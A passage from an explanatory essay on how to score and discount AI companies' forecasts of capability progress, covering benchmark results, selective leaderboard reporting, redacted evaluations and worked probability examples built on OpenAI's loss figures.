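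At about the same time, the website AI Digest asked 421 people for forecasts about AI at the end of 2025. Most of them were early in their careers and expected AI to progress quickly. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the actual results, which can also be used to score the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
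| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

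Before many people answered, OpenAI's o3 had raised two of the starting scores to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

Both sets of forecasts were slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified and much too low for Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench was also too low, but they had assumed agents with little tuning and warned that reasoning models might make all their forecasts too conservative. They expected agents to reach expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached that level by the end of 2025, which was within the range, but a range of nearly eight years would have been of little use to a planner.

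Survey respondents did worse on effects in the wider world. They underestimated revenue by almost half and greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which respondents had given only a 30% chance of happening.

People with only public data predicted results on two well-known benchmarks a year ahead to within about eight points. Nobody can say whether the companies would have done better, because they published no forecasts for the same questions, but a company that claims special insight should be able to.

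The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is a good model for tracking forecasts. It ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them in the next. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. That percentage alone is a weak measure of skill, since anyone can raise it by choosing easier questions, but readers can see the misses and judge the questions.

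### What companies choose to publish

A company that publishes only true results can still mislead people by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it makes ten independent forecasts, each with a 30% chance of being very accurate. The chance that at least one is very accurate is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. If the company publishes only that one, readers see an impressive result and don't know that the method usually fails. There's no evidence that OpenAI did this with its GPT-4 forecasts, but outsiders can't rule it out.

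#### Picking the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) provides the best evidence of selective reporting in AI. It found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena site, then publish the best score and withhold the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Some of the gain from this is luck. If equally good versions have measured scores with standard deviation $s$, the best score will on average exceed the true level by about $1.5s$ for ten versions and $2s$ for 27. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got ratings 17 points apart, which suggests that $s$ is roughly 15. The best of 27 identical versions would then score about 30 points above its true level on average. A model with a real 30-point lead over its opponent would win about 54% of votes, so the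 difference in quality is small, but 30 points is enough to change rankings on a crowded leaderboard.

Singh and several colleagues work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. The site's operators dispute parts of the study and argue that new votes after a release correct the bias. New votes should do so for models that stay on the leaderboard long enough, but most of the publicity comes at launch. Pimpale and colleagues also used this site's ratings to make their forecasts, so selective testing can affect outsiders' predictions too.

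#### Different measures at different companies

Companies also choose how to define success. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of 4–8 hour tasks without help in October. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person, and each company uses its own AI system to judge success.

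Anthropic warns readers about some of its numbers. It says its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold, but Anthropic expects the true effect was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a similar staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

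OpenAI and Anthropic each measure pretraining loss on their own private code, so their values aren't comparable, even though loss looks like a more objective measure. The two companies also split text into tokens differently, which affects the loss per token. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters of code. One splits them into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, and the other splits them into 300 tokens and has a loss of 0.75 per token. Both have a total loss of 225, so they predict the text equally well, although the second model's loss per token looks 17% better.

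Losses from models that split text into tokens differently would be comparable if the models were tested on the same text and each model's total loss were divided by the number of characters. An outside evaluator could collect newly written code, run every company's base model on it and publish the loss per character. The evaluator would have to replace the code regularly because it could end up in training data.

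#### Redacted evaluations

Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they don't always control what they publish. Anthropic had the right to redact parts of METR's October assessment of the company, and said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and say whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. It also listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

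These terms are better than silence because readers at least know that evidence is missing, but they still can't check whether it supports the conclusion. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. Anthropic's reason for them has some merit, though. Details of how it speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and many people who want more disclosure also want slower progress.

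### Evidence from other fields

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsors' interests affect published results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had no industry funding. Industry-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of industry-funded ones would.

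The usual checks on study quality didn't explain the difference. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment. The bias probably comes from choices these checks miss, such as which rival treatment to test against or which outcomes to report. An AI company makes similar choices when it decides which benchmarks and competing models to include in a launch announcement.

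The ratio of 1.27 doesn't transfer directly to AI. Drug trials usually have to follow a written plan and satisfy a regulator. Most AI benchmark results face neither requirement, so the effect in AI could be larger. But anyone can test a released model within hours, which makes some exaggerations easy to catch.

Research on managers' earnings forecasts shows that the direction of bias depends on what the forecaster gains. Rogers and Stocken (2005), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that managers were more willing to slant a forecast in their own interest when investors would struggle to detect the bias. Managers often benefit from beating a low forecast, and Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2014) found that managers' real expectations tend to be near the top of the range they publish rather than the middle.

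Executives are also overconfident when they have no obvious reason to mislead anyone. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examined more than 13,000 forecasts of the US stock market by financial executives. The executives gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, but the result fell within them only 36% of the time. An AI leader's forecast may therefore be honest and still have far too narrow a range.

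### What the law allows

US law gives companies considerable protection when forecasts fail. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations without being sued whenever a forecast turned out wrong.

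The protection covers only companies that already file reports with the US securities regulator, such as Meta and Microsoft, and excludes statements made in an initial public offering. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they made the forecasts in the table, so this law didn't cover them. But courts also tend to dismiss legal claims over vague optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on. The law can protect a forecast such as "AI will write 90% of our code", but not a statement about the present such as "AI writes 90% of our code", which can already be false when it is made.

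The law makes vague forecasts safer for a company than precise claims about its current models. The absence of a successful lawsuit is very weak evidence that a forecast was reasonable. When a company gives the standard warning that results may differ, it doesn't say how likely it thinks that is.

### Reasons to give companies credit

Companies see results from their unreleased models months before outsiders do, and they know how much computing power they have ordered. This should make them better at predicting their next model, and OpenAI had such information when it set the intern goal. The advantage is less clear in longer forecasts, where inside knowledge can also make companies overconfident, as with Intel's clock speeds. Schrittwieser's successful forecast continued a public trend and needed no secret data.

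It makes sense to give more weight to disclosures that hurt the company making them, and OpenAI has made some. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hesitated to publish its loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, and Mowshowitz reports that METR confirmed this harm was real. OpenAI also published how often its agents needed help, which doesn't make the agents look good. But the loss figures also showed investors a sharp improvement and supported OpenAI's own proposal for common limits, so some reason for suspicion remains.

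Companies sometimes have reason to understate their progress, because a high score on a dangerous skill can trigger safety restrictions and attract regulators. Many people in the AI Digest survey expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores for this reason, but the companies reported them, which is partly why these respondents' forecasts were too low.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a more plausible case of understatement. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"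 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which matters most near a threshold. Amodei had rounded up when telling an interviewer how much of Anthropic's code AI wrote, while Anthropic rounded down in the risk report, which governments and safety researchers read closely. Two statements from one company can't establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to consider a claim's audience when judging which way it is likely to be wrong.

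## Turning a company's claim into a discounted forecast

To turn a company's claim into a probability or a range of dates, a forecaster has to apply the evidence on loss, benchmarks, trends and company records in a sensible order. Discounting the claim can shift the central estimate, widen the range or do both, but some claims need little discounting.

### The procedure

1. **Place the claim on the ladder.** It may concern loss, benchmark scores, a trend over time or the arrival of a named ability. This comes first because the level determines which errors matter. A loss forecast has only its own error, while an arrival claim usually combines errors from several levels.
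2. **Restate it with a measure, a horizon and an error range.** If the company named no measure, the forecaster has to choose one and should say so, since a different choice could give a different answer.
3. **Set the range from base rates.** Use the errors of past forecasts, not how closely a curve fits past data. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that ranges calculated from the fit are too narrow. For a yearly series, their random-walk formula gives a starting range.
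4. **Allow for a trend break in either direction.** Give each plausible rate of progress a weight. The allowance for faster progress should be larger in mathematics and programming, because Epoch AI found its clearest speed-ups there.
5. **Multiply by the chance that each link holds.** The usual links run from loss to benchmark and from benchmark to work. Each probability should assume that the earlier links held. Then add the chance of reaching the same result by another route.
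6. **Adjust for the company's record and disclosure.** This comes late because the evidence is thin, with only six forecasts clear enough to score. Move the central estimate only if the company's misses lean one way. If it publishes too little to check, widen the range.
7. **Write down what would change the estimate.** Name the observation, the date and the size of the change, because it's easy to explain away a surprise afterwards.

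### Reference classes and combined forecasts

The third step is a form of reference-class forecasting, which means predicting a case from the results of similar past cases before looking at its details. Planners of large construction projects use it because their own estimates are often wrong. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast and road projects 20% more.

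British guidance from 2004 turned records of past cost overruns into corrections for new estimates. A rail planner who wanted an even chance of staying within budget had to add 40% to the estimate, and one who wanted an 80% chance had to add 57%. The 40% corrects for the typical overrun, and the further 17 percentage points allow for the spread of past errors. AI forecasts need the same two corrections, but their errors have gone in both directions, so there is no standard percentage to add.

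Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, measured how much training in such methods improves forecasts. In a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, people who received less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than people who received none. The training covered several techniques, including reference classes and averaging, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

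The evidence for combining forecasts is more direct. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed 30 comparisons and found that a simple average had 12.5% less error than the typical forecast in it, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. The formula given earlier for averaging benchmark tasks explains why the gain is modest. If two equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the typical error by 13%. The reduction is 29% if the errors are independent and under 3% if their correlation is 0.9. A second forecast from the same OpenAI chart adds almost nothing, so it's worth looking for one that uses different data. Farmer and Lafond likewise recommend using expert opinion alongside historical trends.

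### A full example: OpenAI's 0.68–0.70 window

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. The claim includes no date or specific ability, so the forecaster has to supply both.

#### When might the loss get there?

The starting point is 0.76. OpenAI says a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at that level, according to overfeed.news. OpenAI's chart also includes an internal model that Mowshowitz describes as a further step beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company may already be a little below 0.76.

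The two rates that Cotra and Denain estimated give very different waiting times:

| Loss | At 0.156 a year | At 0.022 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 4.6 months | 2.7 years |
| 0.69 | 5.4 months | 3.2 years |
| 0.68 | 6.2 months | 3.6 years |

Counting from 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the figures, the loss would reach 0.69 in early May 2027 at the fast rate or in late January 2030 at the slow one.

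The forecast uses an illustrative weight of 60% on the fast rate. Trends like this have broken about once in five years, which implies only about an 8% chance of a break within five months and would put the weight at about 92%. The weight is lower because the fast rate has lasted only nine months, and it should fade if gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog. Outsiders also lack a chart of loss against training compute, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes OpenAI had included. Without it, they can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods, so they can't judge how easily OpenAI could repeat it.

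Neither rate will hold exactly. Suppose that under each one the 80% range runs from about half the central waiting time to about twice it. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 in log units, which is also an assumption. With weight $w$ on the fast rate, the chance of reaching 0.69 within $t$ months is

$$P(T \le t) = w\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/5.4)}{0.5}\right) + (1-w)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/38)}{0.5}\right)$$

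where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. This gives:

| Loss of 0.69 by | $w$ = 40% | $w$ = 60% | $w$ = 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2027 | 23% | 35% | 47% |
| November 2027 | 38% | 57% | 76% |
| November 2028 | 51% | 67% | 83% |
| November 2029 | 67% | 78% | 89% |

In the middle column, the median date is August 2027, with an 80% range of March 2027 to May 2031. Starting from 0.74 instead of 0.76 raises the 57% to only 61%.

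Averaging the two central dates, which gives September 2028, would be a mistake because neither rate leads to that date, and only about 10% of the probability falls between November 2027 and November 2028. A real slowdown could be partial, though. If the loss fell by 0.05 a year, for example, it would take 17 months to reach 0.69.

The trend could also speed up again. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly made by AI, is possible as early as 2027. Doubling the fast rate would cut the wait from 5.4 months to 2.7. That matters a lot to someone planning for spring 2027, but it barely changes the forecast for November, because the wait would probably be over by then even without the doubling.

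#### What might a model do at that level?

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news. That fall of 0.08 is close to the 0.07 in this example, and it came with a jump from around the 10th to the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. A model with a loss of 0.69 therefore seems very likely to have some impressive new ability, but this forecast is of little use for planning because almost any impressive result would satisfy it.

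A more useful version names a result, such as OpenAI's agents completing at least 70% of its researchers' 4–8 hour tasks without help by 22 November 2027. The figure was 35% in October 2026. Extending the recent trend in the 50% work horizon would bring it to a little over 60% by then, so reaching 70% would take slightly faster progress. This result is only a stand-in for "transformative", and someone worried about cyberattacks would choose a different one.

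Let $A$ mean that the loss reaches 0.69 by that date, and $B$ that the agents reach 70%. Then

$$P(B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

The second term covers gains from post-training. Ivanov found that open models kept improving at about half the usual rate when their loss stayed fixed, so $P(B \mid \text{not } A)$ shouldn't be zero. Illustrative values are 50% if the loss gets there and 25% if it doesn't:

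$$0.57 \times 0.50 + 0.43 \times 0.25 \approx 39\%$$

Multiplying only the first two numbers would have given 29%.

OpenAI's record gives no clear reason to move this estimate up or down. The company was too cautious about scientific discoveries, and it met its research-intern goal by its own measure. But its own AI classifier would judge whether the agents succeeded, on a mix of tasks that changes over time. That is a reason to try a wide range for the link between loss and ability:

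| Assumption | Central value | Values tried | Chance of reaching 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the fast rate | 60% | 40% or 80% | 35% or 44% |
| Chance if the loss reaches 0.69 | 50% | 30% or 70% | 28% or 51% |
| Chance if it doesn't | 25% | 10% or 40% | 33% or 46% |
| All three together | – | All low or all high | 18% or 63% |

What a loss of 0.69 would lead to matters more here than the sevenfold difference between the two rates, which has attracted most of the attention.

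#### A second forecast

One can also forecast the agents' success rate without using loss. Their 50% work horizon was 2.2 hours in October 2026. Doubling every five months would take it to about 13 hours by November 2027, but a 70% success rate on these tasks requires a horizon of about 20 hours. With seven months of history and a volatility of 0.5, the random-walk formula gives a standard deviation of 0.88 in log units and a 31% chance of reaching 20 hours.

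The average of the two forecasts, 39% and 31%, is 35%. Both depend on OpenAI's reports about its own agents, so combining them probably helps less than it did in Armstrong's typical comparison, but it's still reassuring that they are close.

#### What would change the estimate

If OpenAI has trained no model with a loss of 0.69 by late May 2027, the weight on the fast rate should fall from 60% to about 38%, since the fast rate implied a 59% chance of such a model by then. If there is still none in November 2027, the weight should fall to about 8%. These updates require OpenAI to report its losses, because the lack of an announcement doesn't show that no such model exists.

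A chart of loss against compute would also help. If most of the 2026 improvement came from a single large increase in compute, the slower rate would deserve more weight. The faster rate would deserve more weight if loss fell faster than compute alone could explain and better methods were still arriving.

### Two shorter examples

#### The next run of a fixed recipe

Suppose a company says its next model, trained with the same recipe and ten times the compute of its largest run so far, will have a loss of 1.98. That run had a loss of 2.10, and the fitted curve has a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.15. All these numbers are invented.

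The arithmetic is right: $1.70 + 0.40 \times 10^{-0.15} = 1.98$. The claim is only about loss, so the forecast doesn't have to account for how loss relates to benchmarks or work. If the company has shown that its past forecasts were usually within a factor of 1.5 in compute, the range is 1.97 to 2.00. If it has published no past errors, a factor of three seems more prudent, which widens the range to 1.94 to 2.03.

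The discounted forecast keeps the company's central estimate. A change in the training recipe or a shortage of fresh training text would require a new forecast.

#### Automating a profession

Now suppose a company says that AI will replace tax preparers by the end of 2028. A testable version is that AI will do at least half the work that human tax preparers did in 2026, without a person redoing it. Three things have to happen, and the probabilities are again illustrative:

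| Condition | Central | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models reach the necessary benchmark scores | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| If so, they are reliable enough on real tax returns | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| If so, firms and clients hand over the work in time | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 7% | 1% | 20% |

The second condition gets only 40% because GPT-5.5 Pro was so inconsistent on TaxBench. The third is low because firms would have to change their software, their insurance and how they check returns within about two years.

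The company could still be right about where tax work is heading, even if its claim has only a 7% chance of coming true by 2028. With four more years, the three probabilities might be 95%, 80% and 60%, which multiply to 46%. Most of the discount on a claim like this reflects doubt about the date.

### Common mistakes

Many people discount a company's forecast only toward slower progress, as if it were the fastest possible outcome. In February 2026, OpenAI's past trend implied that its loss would fall by 0.02 over the next nine months. Someone who halved that rate would have expected a fall of 0.01, but the actual fall was about 0.12. A forecaster who changes only the central estimate may move it in the wrong direction and probably leaves the range too narrow. It helps to ask what could make the company's forecast too low before deciding how far to cut it.

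Counting one piece of evidence twice is harder to notice. The capability trend sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. nostalgebraist points out that the leading edge isn't moving four times as fast as it originally did, because OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold at different times. The same error can affect probabilities. If two independent findings each double the odds of a claim, they raise an even chance to 80%. If the second is a news report about the first, the chance rises only to 67%. In the OpenAI example, the short record and the possible backlog are partly the same doubt, so cutting the weight on the fast rate separately for each would count the overlap twice.

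A company's silence is usually weak evidence. On 30 November 2026, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their losses. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses, which had also been falling, so the earlier silence hadn't hidden a stall. Suppose a good result has a 50% chance, and a company would publish a good result 30% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Silence then lowers the chance of a good result only to 44%. If the company had promised to publish, and would do so 90% of the time after a good result and 20% after a bad one, silence would lower the chance to 11%. A forecaster should check what a company normally discloses before drawing a conclusion from its silence.

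Multiplying the probabilities of related conditions as if they were independent often makes a claim look less likely than it is. Three independent conditions with a 60% chance each will all hold 22% of the time. But if AI progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each condition a 90% chance, or slow, giving each a 30% chance, then all three hold 38% of the time. Each condition still has a 60% chance overall, but fast progress makes all of them more likely. This is why each probability in the tax example assumes that the earlier conditions held. Splitting a claim into many steps can cause the same problem, since ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35% even if the last few are nearly certain once the others have happened.
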